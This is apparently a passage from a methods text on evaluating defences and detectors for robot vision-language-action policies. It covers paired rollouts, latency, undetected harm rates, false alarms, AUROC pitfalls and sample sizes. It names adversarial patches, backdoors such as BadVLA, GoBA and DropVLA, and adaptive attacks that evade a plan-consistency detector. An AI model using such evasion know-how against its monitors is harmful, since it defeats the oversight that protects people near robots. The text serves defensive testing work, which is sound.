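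When an intervening defence raises success, the gain may come from its response rather than its detector. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, tested this on ordinary failures, without an attacker. Their system monitors π0.5 for signs that it has stalled, then hands control to a small trained network for 40 steps. On a simulated hammering task, this raised success by 13.5 points. A crude replacement that waited a fixed time and then moved the arm back to an earlier position raised it by 15.3 points, and the study detected no difference between the two. Merely pausing the arm had almost no effect. If the blue side credits its detector with a gain, it should show that the same response does worse when triggered by a timer.

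### When identical runs disagree

All of this assumes that repeating a run gives the same result, which is false for many policies. Sheng and colleagues ran π0.5 three times from each starting state without changing anything, and the three outcomes disagreed for 39% to 60% of the starting states, depending on the task. The variation came from the random numbers from which π0.5 builds its actions, not from the simulator. When they fixed those numbers too, three repeats agreed on all 100 starting states they tried.

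This variation can make a defence look much better than it is. Of the hammering rollouts that had failed without the intervention, 63.5% succeeded with it, but 43.2% also succeeded when the policy ran again without it. An attack can also look stronger than it is, since some of the rollouts it seems to break would have failed on a second try anyway.

The difference between two success rates is safer. Let *b* be the success rate without the intervention, ρ the share of failures that turn into successes, and β the share of successes that turn into failures. Then

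net change = ρ(1 − *b*) − β*b*.

On the hammering task, the net change is 0.635 × 0.46 − 0.291 × 0.54, or about 13.5 points. For a plain re-run, it is 0.432 × 0.46 − 0.368 × 0.54, which is zero. Random variation rescues some rollouts and breaks others, which cancels out in the net change but inflates both counts. Testers who want to report these counts need a second clean, undefended run from every starting state as a placebo.

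Testers can also remove the variation by fixing the policy's random numbers. As *Retriever* (2026) explains, a policy that samples its actions is equivalent to a deterministic function of the observation and a stream of random numbers, so testers can log those numbers and replay them. They should record the initial scene separately. For instance, in the setup of *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026), the seed controls only the policy's sampling, while the episode number determines the initial scene, so two runs with the same seed may start from different scenes.

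Some defences query the policy several extra times per step. If each run draws its random numbers from a single stream, every extra query uses up numbers, so the defended run gets different numbers from the undefended one from then on. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) avoids a similar problem in simulated robot teams, where chance decides which messages get through. It computes each message's random number from the scenario's seed and the message's details, so the same message gets the same number in every condition. For a robot policy, testers could compute the number from the starting state and the time step.

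Sheng and colleagues left the sampling random because a deployed policy also samples its actions. Fixing the random numbers helps show what an attack changed in a particular rollout, while sampling freely over several repeats gives a better estimate of how often the attack works.

Hardware also adds variation. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO with everything but the hardware fixed. Repeated runs on the same machine matched bit for bit. On a machine with a different processor but the same type of graphics card, the simulator state diverged on all ten tasks, and on five of them the difference reached the images and the robot's actions. On one task, the simulator states differed very slightly from the first step, and the difference appeared in the images at step 54, the actions at step 58 and the success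 signal at step 88. With a different graphics card, the actions diverged at step 10.

Simulators that compute physics on the graphics card, such as Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, can give different results even when every seed is fixed. According to *GPUSimBench* (2026), the card may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and contact between objects then amplifies the tiny differences. Rendering can also affect results. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) retested a published model with the official seeds, and the scores on three tasks were off by more than 27%. It notes that small changes in lighting and shadows between runs can have a large effect on a policy.

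Success rates can also drift between sessions for no known reason. Sheng and colleagues ran the same code eleven times on the same 324 pairs of rollouts, and the success rate without any intervention varied by 14.5 points, more than chance would explain. Testers should therefore run all the conditions for a starting state on one machine and in one session, rather than reuse an undefended baseline from an earlier session or another paper. A physical robot has no seed, so the best available placebo is a repeat from the same intended arrangement of objects.

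### Removing the patch partway through

Comparing whole rollouts doesn't show how quickly a defence has to act. Even if the defence removes a patch perfectly, the robot is still wherever the attack has taken it. To measure how much this hurts performance, Wu and colleagues saved the simulator's state during an attack, restored it without the patch, and let the same policy continue.

OpenVLA-OFT was attacked with EDPA in 100 episodes each on LIBERO-Long and LIBERO-Goal. The policy outputs actions in chunks of eight steps and runs at 20 steps per second, so five chunks take two seconds. With the EDPA patch in view throughout, the success rate fell from 91% to 9% on Long and from 94% to 20% on Goal. With a random patch, it was 80% on Long and 95% on Goal.

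These experiments measure time from the onset, when the patch begins to influence the robot, which may be some time after the patch appears. At each chunk boundary *t*, the method computes the policy's action with and without the patch and takes the average absolute difference *d*ₜ between them. The onset *t*\* is the first boundary where both *d*ₜ and *d*ₜ₊₁ exceed the 95th percentile of the same measurement with a random patch. The median onset was step 10 on Goal and step 58 on Long.

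Let *Q*(*s*, *H*) be the probability that the policy, with the patch gone, completes the task from state *s* within the *H* steps that remain. SR_c(*k*) is the average of *Q* over the states that the episodes have reached *k* chunks after onset under condition *c*. The persistent effect of the attack is then

Γ_c(*k*) = SR_c(*k*) − SR_adv(*k*),

the recovery rate under a comparison condition minus the recovery rate under the attack. Every condition has the same number of steps left, so a shorter deadline can't explain the gap. One comparison condition is a clean rollout. Three others test simpler explanations for why the robot fails to recover:

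- **Random patch.** It has the same size and position as the attack, so it tests whether covering part of the image is enough.
- **Matched error.** There is no patch. Instead, at each boundary the experimenters add an error to the policy's clean action, as large on average as the one the attack caused but in a random direction. If the attack changed the action by ρ on average per dimension, the added error is ρ**u**/*m*(**u**), where **u** is the random direction and *m* takes the average absolute value.
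- **Fixed direction.** This works the same way, but one random direction **u** applies for the whole episode, so the errors keep pushing the arm the same way.

The table gives the percentage of episodes that recovered. The clean condition is not in it because it recovered every time.

| Suite and chunks after onset | Attack | Fixed direction | Matched error | Random patch | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
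| Long, 0 | 77.9 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 94.8 | 77 |
| Long, 1 | 70.7 | 96.0 | 97.3 | 93.3 | 75 |
| Long, 2 | 64.9 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 94.6 | 74 |
| Long, 5 | 36.2 | 87.0 | 89.9 | 95.7 | 69 |
| Goal, 0 | 96.8 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 93 |
| Goal, 5 | 39.3 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 89 |

After two seconds of attack on Long, the robot recovered in 36.2% of episodes, compared with 87.0% and 89.9% for the two error controls. So the attack impairs recovery more than covering the image or pushing the arm equally hard in one direction, though Wu and colleagues do not know why. The attack may push the arm in directions that matter for the task, which a random push rarely does. That would fit the results, but they did not test it.

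A failure to recover here means the robot ran out of steps. No object left the workspace in any of these rollouts, so the policy might have completed some of the tasks with more time. The experiments also cover only one kind of patch and two simulated suites. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with the random patch on the older OpenVLA and again found a gap (39 points after five chunks), but that policy shares its underlying model with OpenVLA-OFT.

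### Saving and restoring a state

These comparisons are only valid if a restored rollout continues exactly as the original did. Wu and colleagues found that the standard LIBERO snapshot leaves out three things:

1. The internal command of the gripper's controller. Without it, the first action after restoring changed by 0.148 on the normalised action scale.
2. The camera image and joint readings from the moment of the snapshot, which the policy needs for its first decision.
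3. Variables that determine where fixtures stand and how the scene looks. Without them, some pixels were off by as much as 198 out of 255, even though the saved physics state was identical.

An error of this kind could easily be mistaken for an effect of the attack. To rule it out, they restored each saved state, changed nothing and let the rollout continue. They kept the state only if the robot repeated the original actions exactly and stopped at the same step with the same outcome.

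Snapshots in other simulators can be incomplete too. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), which uses a two-dimensional physics simulator, also saves how long objects have been touching, because many of its tasks count as solved only after sustained contact. If a snapshot restored the positions but reset those timers, the two branches would no longer match.

Restored states can also be used to test whether an alarm was worth acting on. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) saved states throughout unattacked rollouts and ran 128,340 continuations from them. Either the policy carried on, or the robot first followed a fixed script in which it froze, released its grip if necessary and backed away. A state counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate put the chance of success at 50% or more. Of 66 failed rollouts by OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, 14 contained a recoverable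 state if the policy could only carry on, and 34 did if the script was also available. Whether an alarm comes in time therefore depends on what the robot can do in response. In some other conditions, the script made things worse.

### The cost of acting late

Wu and colleagues also measured how what a defence can achieve changes with intervention latency, the time from when an attack takes effect to when the defence acts. They trained a recovery adapter, an add-on for the policy, on states that attacks had produced. The adapter steers the policy towards the actions it would have taken without the patch, while the patch is still in view. The test patches came from different rollouts and random seeds than the training patches.

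The experimenters switched the adapter on at a chosen moment instead of using a detector. On Long, the policy recovered in 7.7% of episodes with no defence, in 47.4% when the adapter took over one chunk after onset, and in 20.5% when it took over five chunks after onset. On Goal, waiting the four extra chunks (1.6 seconds) reduced recovery from 88.1% to 39.3%.

Ordinary training on patched images did about as well as the adapter, with 48.7% after one chunk and 21.8% after five. The choice between these methods mattered much less than the delay, so waiting two seconds for a detector to gather evidence may reduce performance by more than a better response could restore.

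### Which starting states count

On LIBERO, drawing new, unfiltered starting states seems to change success rates little. Jiang and colleagues drew new states with the official generator and ran three policies 10,000 times each, and success rates changed by less than one percentage point. Results from such states are therefore comparable with published ones.

In their tests on a physical arm, Wang, Han and colleagues counted only tasks on which the robot succeeded without the patch, such as putting a carrot on a plate. The often-quoted failure rate of 43% applies only to those tasks. Filtering this way is a sensible way to measure what an attack breaks, but the figure is not comparable with the simulated failure rates in the same paper, which include tasks that OpenVLA would have failed anyway.

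If testers apply such a filter to single rollouts, random variation makes the attack look stronger than it is, because some of the clean successes were lucky. On the hammering task of Sheng and colleagues, a plain re-run failed in 36.8% of the cases where the first run had succeeded, so an attack that did nothing would have scored 36.8% under this filter. OpenVLA on a real arm may well be more consistent, and repeating the clean trials would measure the difference.

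Episodes can also drop out during an experiment. Wu and colleagues counted an episode at a given point only if every condition still had a valid state to restore, which on Long reduced the number of episodes from 77 at onset to 69 after five chunks. The recovery rates at those two points therefore describe slightly different sets of episodes. The clean condition succeeded in all 77 of the initial episodes but in only 91% of episodes overall, so the 77 were not typical.

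The dropouts cannot overturn the result. After five chunks, 25 of the 69 episodes recovered from the attack. If all eight missing episodes had recovered too, the rate would have been 33 out of 77, or 43%. Under the fixed-direction control, 60 of the 69 episodes recovered. If none of the missing eight had, the rate would have been 60 out of 77, or 78%. Even in this worst case, the gap is 35 points. Any study that loses episodes can do the same calculation.

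The adapter results come from a stricter selection of 26 episodes on Long, all starting from states where the policy could still have recovered if the patch had disappeared. The 47.4% therefore applies only to cases where rescue was possible, and the rate over all attacked rollouts could be quite different.

Testers should write down their eligibility rule before they see any attacked rollout, and base it only on the clean, undefended ones. A rule that depends on the defended rollouts can hide what the test is meant to find. For example, if testers drop every rollout that the defence halted early, they also drop the defence's false alarms. They should also report the result over all starting states, which any joint score for harm and false alarms needs.

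## Scoring harm, timely detection and false alarms together

Running every condition from the same starting states lets testers match each attacked rollout with its clean counterpart and with the detector's alarms. They need this match because overall failure and alarm rates don't show how much harm the detector missed. If an attack makes half the rollouts fail and the detector raises an alarm in half the rollouts, it could have missed anywhere from none to all of the failures, depending on which rollouts had alarms.

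### The undetected harm rate

The score for each starting state depends on whether the matched clean run succeeded, whether the attacked run failed, and whether an alarm came while there was still time to prevent the harm.

| Clean run | Attacked run | Alarm in time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | Failed | No | Undetected harm |
| Succeeded | Failed | Yes | Harm that the alarm could prevent |
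| Succeeded | Succeeded | Yes | Attack noticed, but harmless |
| Succeeded | Succeeded | No | Attack without effect |
| Failed | Either | Either | No harm that testers can blame on the attack |

The undetected harm rate is the share of starting states in the first row. For starting state *i*, let *C*ᵢ be 1 if the clean run succeeded, *F*ᵢ be 1 if the attacked run failed, and *D*ᵢ be 1 if an alarm came in time. Each is 0 otherwise. Then, over *N* starting states,

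*U* = (1/*N*) Σ *C*ᵢ *F*ᵢ (1 − *D*ᵢ).

*N* includes the starting states where the attack did nothing. Dividing by the number of harmful rollouts alone would give the miss rate, which can be the same whether an attack ruins two rollouts or two hundred.

Whether an alarm is in time depends on the kind of harm and on the robot's response. Halting the arm can prevent a collision but not a failed task, which is what most LIBERO studies count, because a halted robot doesn't finish the task either. If a detector halts the robot, testers should score a harm that a halt can prevent, or count halted tasks as a separate outcome. In a simulator, they can restore the state at the moment of the alarm and run the response from there, since even a short delay can make recovery unlikely. On hardware, they can agree on a deadline beforehand, such as one action chunk after the attack takes effect. An alarm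 before the attack begins is a false alarm, even if it stops a rollout that would have been attacked later.

Chance failures also inflate *U* when the policy samples its actions. On the hammering task of Sheng and colleagues, about 20% of starting states gave a success on the first run and a failure on a plain re-run. An attack that did nothing would therefore have an undetected harm rate of about 20% against a detector that never raised an alarm. Testers can measure this effect with the placebo, a second clean run, and should report the result next to *U*.

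A detector that raises an alarm at the first step of every rollout has an undetected harm rate (*U*) of zero. *U* is therefore hard to interpret without the false alarm rate per rollout and the policy's success rate on clean tasks with the defence running. Both figures are needed because a false alarm that halts the robot fails the task, while one that triggers a brief correction may not affect success.

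### How false alarms accumulate

A detector may check hundreds of images in one rollout, so a false alarm rate that sounds low for a single check can be far too high for a task. At 1% per check, the chance of at least one false alarm in 300 independent checks is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

To keep false alarms to 5% of clean rollouts, the rate per check would have to be about 0.017%, or one check in 5,800.

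Real checks are not independent, because neighbouring images look alike. A detector that flags one image will probably flag the next, so false alarms come in bursts. If a burst lasts 30 checks on average, a clean rollout of 300 checks with a false-alarm rate of 1% per check contains 0.1 bursts on average, and only about 10% of clean rollouts have a false alarm. If a detector flags either every check in a rollout or none, only 1% of clean rollouts have one. The rate per check is therefore a poor guide to the rate per rollout, which testers have to measure on whole clean rollouts.

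False alarms can also cluster by task. *TMT*, the study of backdoor detection, tested Deep SVDD, an older anomaly detector, on seven tasks the detector had not seen in training. Under one backdoor, Deep SVDD flagged 42.86% of the attacked rollouts and the same share of the clean ones. This is three sevenths, so it probably raised an alarm in every rollout of three tasks and in none of the other four.

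To control false alarms per rollout, the blue side should set its threshold on whole rollouts too. It takes the highest score from each clean rollout and picks a threshold that few of these peaks exceed. With 99 clean rollouts, for example, it can use the fifth-highest peak. A hundredth clean rollout from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. For one of its two networks, *TMT* uses a more cautious version of this rule:

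τ = Q₀.₉₉(peaks) + MAD(peaks).

Q₀.₉₉ is the value that 99% of the clean peaks stay below, and MAD, the median absolute deviation, adds a margin that grows with the spread of the peaks.

Such a threshold holds only for rollouts like those used to set it. Longer tasks give the score more chances to peak, and new tasks bring unfamiliar images. When *TMT* trained its detector on clean rollouts from every task, 0.6% of clean rollouts raised a false alarm in the test with the GoBA backdoor. When it trained on three tasks and tested on the other seven, the rate was 8.57%. Combining detectors also adds false alarms. On the seven new tasks, one network flagged 1.14% of clean rollouts and the other flagged 7.43%. These add up to the combined rate, so the two never flagged the same clean rollout. The blue side should therefore calibrate the combined alarm as well as each detector.

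How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how often the detector makes a decision and on the consequences of each false alarm. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), a study of detectors for industrial plants, fixed its limit before any results were available. Its detectors make one decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day and 1% means about 29. A detector that checks 20 times a second would raise about 1,700 a day at 0.1%. The study also points out that a finite set of clean samples allows only certain false alarm rates. With 100 clean rollouts, the rate moves in steps of one percentage point, so testers should report detection at the highest step within the limit.

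False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. If one rollout in 1,000 is under attack and the detector raises a false alarm in 5% of clean rollouts, operators see about 50 false alarms for every real attack. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, can therefore be high in a test where attacks are common but very low in deployment.

### Why AUROC misleads

Many detector papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the detection threshold changes. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is also the detection rate averaged equally over all false alarm rates from 0% to 100%. False alarm rates above 10% therefore get 90% of the weight, although nobody would deploy a robot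 whose detector raises a false alarm in half of its tasks.

Suppose every attacked rollout scores higher than 95% of clean rollouts but lower than the other 5%. The AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold that keeps false alarms below 5% misses every attack. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found a milder form of this problem in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules. Some detectors ranked a family of attacks well but caught few of them at the low false alarm rate meant for deployment.

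In surveillance video, *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) converted such scores into false alarms per hour. When the threshold was low enough to catch 90% of anomalous frames, the median was 26,406 false alarms an hour, even on the datasets the detectors were calibrated for. At ten frames a second, that is nearly three quarters of all frames.

AUROC also doesn't measure how well the blue side chooses a threshold, which it has to do without seeing the attack. On the GoBA backdoor, *TMT* reports an AUROC of 0.940 for STRIP, an older detector, but STRIP caught only 4% of attacked rollouts at its calibrated threshold. It raised no false alarms, so a lower threshold would probably have done better. On a physical arm, by contrast, DUP-MS flagged two thirds of the clean rollouts at the threshold it used, even though its AUROC of 1.000 means that another threshold would have separated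 attacked from clean rollouts without error.

AUROC is still useful for comparing early designs. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of anomaly detectors for reinforcement learning, the detector with the best AUROC also had the lowest false alarm rate at 95% detection for eight of nine kinds of anomaly. For the harder anomalies, however, AUROC, false alarms and detection delay often gave different rankings, and whoever deploys a detector has to decide which matters most.

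### Frames, rollouts and the clock

An AUROC computed over single frames counts 300 images from one rollout as 300 separate results. Correctly flagging frames after the harm has occurred also raises a detector's score. Scoring each rollout by its highest frame score gives one result per rollout, but still counts these late flags as detections.

In *Progress Probes $P^2$*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured how early several detectors detect ordinary failures of π0.5, without an attacker, in 600 simulated rollouts, half of them failures. The table gives each detector's AUROC over whole rollouts and, at a 5% false alarm rate, the percentage of failures detected by each of three points in the rollout. SAFE-MLP and SAFE-LSTM are classifiers trained on the policy's internal features, and the LSTM version has a memory of earlier steps. Robometer, fine-tuned here, is a large vision-language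 model that estimates progress. Progress Probe estimates progress from the policy's features with a linear formula.

| Detector | AUROC | By halfway | By three quarters | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0.930 | 8 | 41 | 77 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.923 | 37 | 59 | 72 |
| Robometer | 0.922 | 34 | 62 | 72 |
| Progress Probe | 0.909 | 19 | 54 | 64 |

SAFE-MLP has the highest AUROC and catches the most failures by the end, but it catches the fewest by halfway. SAFE-LSTM has a slightly lower AUROC but catches more than four times as many failures as SAFE-MLP by halfway, so it is the better detector if preventing the harm requires an alarm in the first half.

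Whole-rollout scores can also measure little more than elapsed time. Progress Probe's suspicion score is the estimated share of the task remaining minus the share expected to remain at that point. The expected share falls as time passes, so the score rises for a robot that never finishes, even if the estimate never changes. Bhardwaj and colleagues have good reason to include time, because lateness is a real sign of failure, but comparing the score with a plain timer would show how much the policy's internal features add.

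*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* measured how much episode length inflates such scores for four failure detectors on 500 LIBERO rollouts. Over whole rollouts, their AUROCs ranged from 0.836 to 1.000. Over the first five replanning steps, which every rollout reached, they ranged from 0.444 to 0.629, and none was distinguishable from chance. The high whole-rollout scores are therefore not evidence that the detectors worked, although with only 14 failures among the 500 rollouts, the low early scores don't prove that they were useless early on.

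It borrows a method from survival analysis and compares, at each step, only the rollouts still running. These have all lasted equally long, so a detector can't use length to tell failures from successes. In a second set of 500 rollouts, with an extra mug in the scene and 51 failures, the best detector during the first seven replanning steps measured how much the policy's actions changed when the instruction was reworded. Its AUROC was about 0.6. By step 12, two others had overtaken it and reached 0.70 to 0.79, but little of the rollout was left. The rollouts still being compared were mostly unusually slow successes, so the late scores come from a selected group. Attack evaluations can use the same method.

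### TMT's results by rollout

The main measures in *TMT* describe whole rollouts. Its trigger detection rate is the share of attacked rollouts with an alarm at any point. Its false rejection rate is the share of clean rollouts with at least one alarm, which is the false alarm rate per rollout. Latency is the number of policy queries from the trigger's appearance to the first alarm at or after it.

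The table gives the results for OpenVLA-OFT on the seven new tasks of LIBERO-Long, or five for DropVLA, judging by the percentages. BadVLA disrupts the task when a white patch appears, GoBA makes the robot go for a different object, and DropVLA opens the gripper.

| Backdoor | AUROC | Detected (%) | False alarms (%) | Latency (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 1.000 | 100 | 0.57 | 0 |
| GoBA | 0.983 | 83.43 | 8.57 | 0.28 |
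| DropVLA | 1.000 | 73.60 | 0 | 5.68 |

These measures come close to an undetected harm rate. The backdoored policies succeeded in about 94% of rollouts without a trigger and in fewer than 1% with one, so nearly every attacked rollout was harmful. Even if every alarm came in time, harm would go undetected in roughly 16% of starting states for GoBA and 25% for DropVLA, despite an AUROC of 1.000 for DropVLA.

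Some of the DropVLA alarms probably came too late. If each query covers eight steps at 20 steps per second, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments on the same policy, the average latency of 5.68 queries is more than two seconds. A robot that has dropped a bowl may still have time to pick it up again, but if the harm is a dropped knife, the example in *TMT*, the alarm comes after the harm. The average also leaves out rollouts without an alarm, so missing the difficult cases can lower it.

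Counting an alarm at any point in a rollout as a detection also credits false alarms raised before the attack. TrustVLA, a competing detector, has a 0.4% detection rate on DropVLA but raised no alarm at or after the trigger in any rollout, so its only counted detection must have been a false alarm before the trigger.

The table's results for new tasks describe detection after a first incident. One of the detector's two networks monitors a single transition between layers of the policy, and the detector chooses that transition after it has flagged a suspicious rollout on a familiar task. The other network needs no such incident, but by itself it caught only 0.57% of GoBA rollouts and 15.2% of DropVLA rollouts on new tasks. An evaluation should report the first incident separately, since it may be the one that causes the damage.

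### When the alarm triggers a correction

When the patch detector of Horiba and colleagues raises an alarm, it triggers the suppression of an internal feature. The detector's false positive rate per frame was 0.39% when the patch appeared three times in a rollout and 0.71% when it appeared ten times. The published recall and precision imply rollouts of roughly 500 frames, so even the lower rate means about two false positives per rollout. If false positives were independent, about 85% of rollouts would contain at least one. They probably cluster, which would make that share lower, but Horiba and colleagues do not give a rate per rollout.

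Halting at every false positive would make this detector unusable, but a brief suppression is much less disruptive. Clean success on π0.5 hardly changed, going from 54.4% without the defence to 54.6% with it. On SmolVLA, a smaller model, it fell from 41.4% to 36.6%.

The benefit was also modest. When the patch appeared ten times, the defence raised π0.5's success from 26.0% to 32.4% with the real detector and to 29.2% with perfect detection. When it appeared three times, success was 49.2% with the real detector and 52.2% with perfect detection. These differences of about three points, in opposite directions, look more like chance than an advantage of imperfect detection. When the patch stayed in view throughout, the defence lowered success from 12.4% to 9.0% with the real detector and to 7.4% with perfect detection.

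On SmolVLA, the defence raised success under ten patch appearances by 1.4 points but lowered clean success by 4.8. If a share *q* of all rollouts is under attack, the defence raises overall success only when 1.4*q* is greater than 4.8(1 − *q*). This requires *q* to be above 77%, an attack rate that few robots face.

It is also unclear what this detector recognises. In a separate test it flagged every frame with a random-noise patch, but only 5.74% of frames with a white patch and 2.17% with a black one. An alarm on random noise is correct if the detector's task is to find foreign objects, but false if its task is to find attacks. The rules should specify the detector's task in advance, and testers should report alarms on non-optimised patches separately from those on clean images.

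### Scores that compress everything into one number

A natural way to summarise a defence is the recovered share, the part of the lost success that it restores:

*R* = (defended success under attack − undefended success under attack) / (clean success − undefended success under attack).

For π0.5 under ten patch appearances, Horiba and colleagues' defence recovers 6.4 of the 28.4 percentage points of success lost to the attack, or 23%. Under three appearances it recovers 2.4 of 7.6 points, or 32%. The second share is larger even though the defence saved fewer tasks. Because only 7.6 points were lost, a one-point change in success would move that share by 13 percentage points. The recovered share also leaves out any drop in success that the defence causes on clean tasks. Testers should report it only alongside the success rates used to calculate it.

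Yeke, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJailBench*, combine security and usefulness. Their benchmark shows a model one image and an instruction, and the model either accepts or refuses. The security rate SR is 1 minus the average success rate of four attacks, and the utility rate UR is the share of harmless instructions that the model accepts. The combined score is their harmonic mean,

2 × SR × UR / (SR + UR),

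which is low whenever either rate is low. A model that refuses everything scores zero.

This score's weakness is that SR averages across attacks. On images from the RH20T robot dataset, a defensive prompt raised the combined score from 56.39 to 67.52. The success rates of two of the four attacks fell from 43% to 19% and from 30% to 7%, but the strongest attack's rose from 99% to 100%. An attacker who can choose would use the strongest attack, and if SR counted only that one, the combined score with the defensive prompt would be zero. The test also ends with the model's answer, so it cannot show whether a robot would have carried out the instruction.

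*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines attack success separately for planning and execution. Planning-level success is the share of tasks where the robot's plan meets the attacker's goal, and execution-level success is the share where the final physical state does. If an attack changes 80% of plans but only 30% of outcomes, something between plan and motion stops most of the attacks that altered the plan. The survey suggests dividing the execution-level rate by the planning-level rate as a rough measure of how well attacks carry over. This ratio works for robots that write out a plan, but many VLA models do not. A patch may also disturb the movement while leaving the plan intact, so execution-level success can be higher than planning-level success. For a detector on a policy of this kind, the harm score should use the execution-level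 rate.

### Counting the worst attack on each starting state

In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) proposed a stricter rule for scoring detectors of manipulated images. They attacked each image in several ways and discarded the attempts that did not fool the classifier. The detector got credit for an image only if it caught every remaining attempt.

Feature squeezing, one of the detectors tested, compares a classifier's predictions on an image and on a simplified copy. On small colour photographs, with one way of limiting the changes an attack could make, its AUROC was 92.8% against attacks that used the standard objective, 73.5% against attacks that made the classifier as uncertain as possible, and 75.4% under the combined rule. The combined score is slightly higher than the worst single score, even though the combined rule is stricter, because each attack fools the classifier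 on a different set of images and the scores therefore cover different cases. Scoring every attack over the same starting states avoids this mismatch.

Applied to robots, the rule counts a starting state as undetected harm if at least one attack causes a failure there without a timely alarm. Adding attacks can only raise the number of such states, so detectors are comparable only if they faced the same number of attacks, built with the same effort. Each extra attack also gives the robot another opportunity to fail by chance, so the placebo needs as many repeated clean runs as there are attacks.

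Granese and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers do not know the detector. Even a large collection of static attacks can miss an attack that evades the detector. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested a detector that checks whether a VLA model's actions agree with its written plan. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector caught 100% of cases in which a static attack swapped the entities named in the text, but only 1.7% under an adaptive attack, which is less than the 5% that random alarms would have caught.

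### A worked example with two detectors

The numbers in this example are invented. Testers compare detectors A and B over 200 starting states. Both raise a false alarm in 5% of clean rollouts, and the clean task success rate is the same with either. An attacked run counts as harmful if it fails and the clean run from the same starting state succeeded. Both detectors face the same static attack, and then the red side builds an adaptive attack against each.

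| Attack | Detector | Harmful runs | Caught in time | Undetected | Undetected harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | A | 160 | 152 | 8 | 4% |
| Static | B | 160 | 128 | 32 | 16% |
| Adaptive | A | 120 | 24 | 96 | 48% |
| Adaptive | B | 90 | 50 | 40 | 20% |

A lets through a quarter as much harm as B on the static attack, but more than twice as much on the adaptive attacks.

The two parts of the score move in different directions here. Both adaptive attacks cause fewer failures than the static one because they also have to keep the suspicion score low, so adapting appears to weaken the attacks if only attack success is measured. B's detection rate falls from 80% to 56%, which could look like a near collapse on its own, but its undetected harm rises by just four points. With 200 starting states, confidence intervals would show that this rise could easily be chance, while the 28-point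 gap between A and B could not.

An attacker could also choose the better of the two attacks for each starting state, as in the rule of Granese and colleagues. The undetected harm rate would then be between 48% and 52% for A and between 20% and 36% for B, depending on how many starting states have undetected failures under both attacks, so B would do better even in its worst case.

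## How many rollouts a claim needs

In the invented example, 200 starting states were too few to show whether adapting the attack raised detector B's undetected harm. Testers need to decide in advance the smallest difference they want to detect, then run enough rollouts to tell it from chance. Robot studies often run too few. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark on a physical robot arm, surveyed 13 papers on real robots from 2023 to 2025. These papers typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals or paired tests. If a robot succeeds in 7 of 10 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 40% to 89%.

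### Why pairing saves rollouts

Suppose testers run an attacked policy with and without a defence from the same *n* starting states. Let *b* be the number of starting states where only the defended rollout succeeds, and *c* the number where only the undefended one does. The defence changes the success rate by (*b* − *c*)/*n*. Starting states where both rollouts succeed or both fail don't affect *b* − *c*, so only the pairs with different outcomes provide evidence about which condition is better.

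McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only those pairs. If the defence makes no difference, each differing pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. This approximation is poor when few pairs differ. For fewer than 25, *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), which compares two versions of a policy on a physical robot, computes the exact coin-toss probability instead. With nine differing pairs in one direction and two in the other, that probability is 6.5%, so even this lopsided result is not significant.

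Let *p*_d be the share of starting states where the outcomes differ, and Δ the difference between the two success rates. The variance of the measured difference is

(*p*_d − Δ²) / *n* with pairing,

[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n* without it,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. Pairing therefore helps when the two conditions mostly succeed and fail from the same starting states. *PhAIL* gives a formula, derived by Connor in 1987, for the number of pairs needed. At 5% significance and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real), it is

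*N* = (1.96√*p*_d + 0.84√(*p*_d − Δ²))² / Δ².

The table applies it to a success rate of 60% against one of 70%.

| Design | Starting states where outcomes differ | Rollouts per condition | Total rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | 10% (the minimum possible) | 77 | 154 |
| Paired | 20% | 155 | 310 |
| Paired | 30% | 234 | 468 |
| Paired, outcomes unrelated | 46% | 359 | 718 |
| Unpaired | – | 356 | 712 |

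If the outcomes of the two rollouts are independent, they differ in 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 46% of pairs, and pairing no longer reduces the number of rollouts needed.

Larger differences take far fewer pairs to detect. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives 57 pairs for a 20-point difference, which matches the formula if outcomes differ in 30% of pairs. A five-point difference takes 312 pairs if outcomes differ in 10% of pairs and 783 if they differ in 25%. *PhAIL* lists about 600 and 1,500 for these two cases, apparently because it counts the rollouts in both conditions.

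Pairing saves few rollouts when the policy samples its actions independently in each run. When Sheng and colleagues ran the unmodified π0.5 twice from the same starting states, the outcomes differed in 38% to 44% of pairs. Using the same random numbers for both runs in a pair, as *When One Step Is Enough* does, lowers this share. If each starting state gets its own random numbers, the results still average over the policy's randomness.

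### Two published gains

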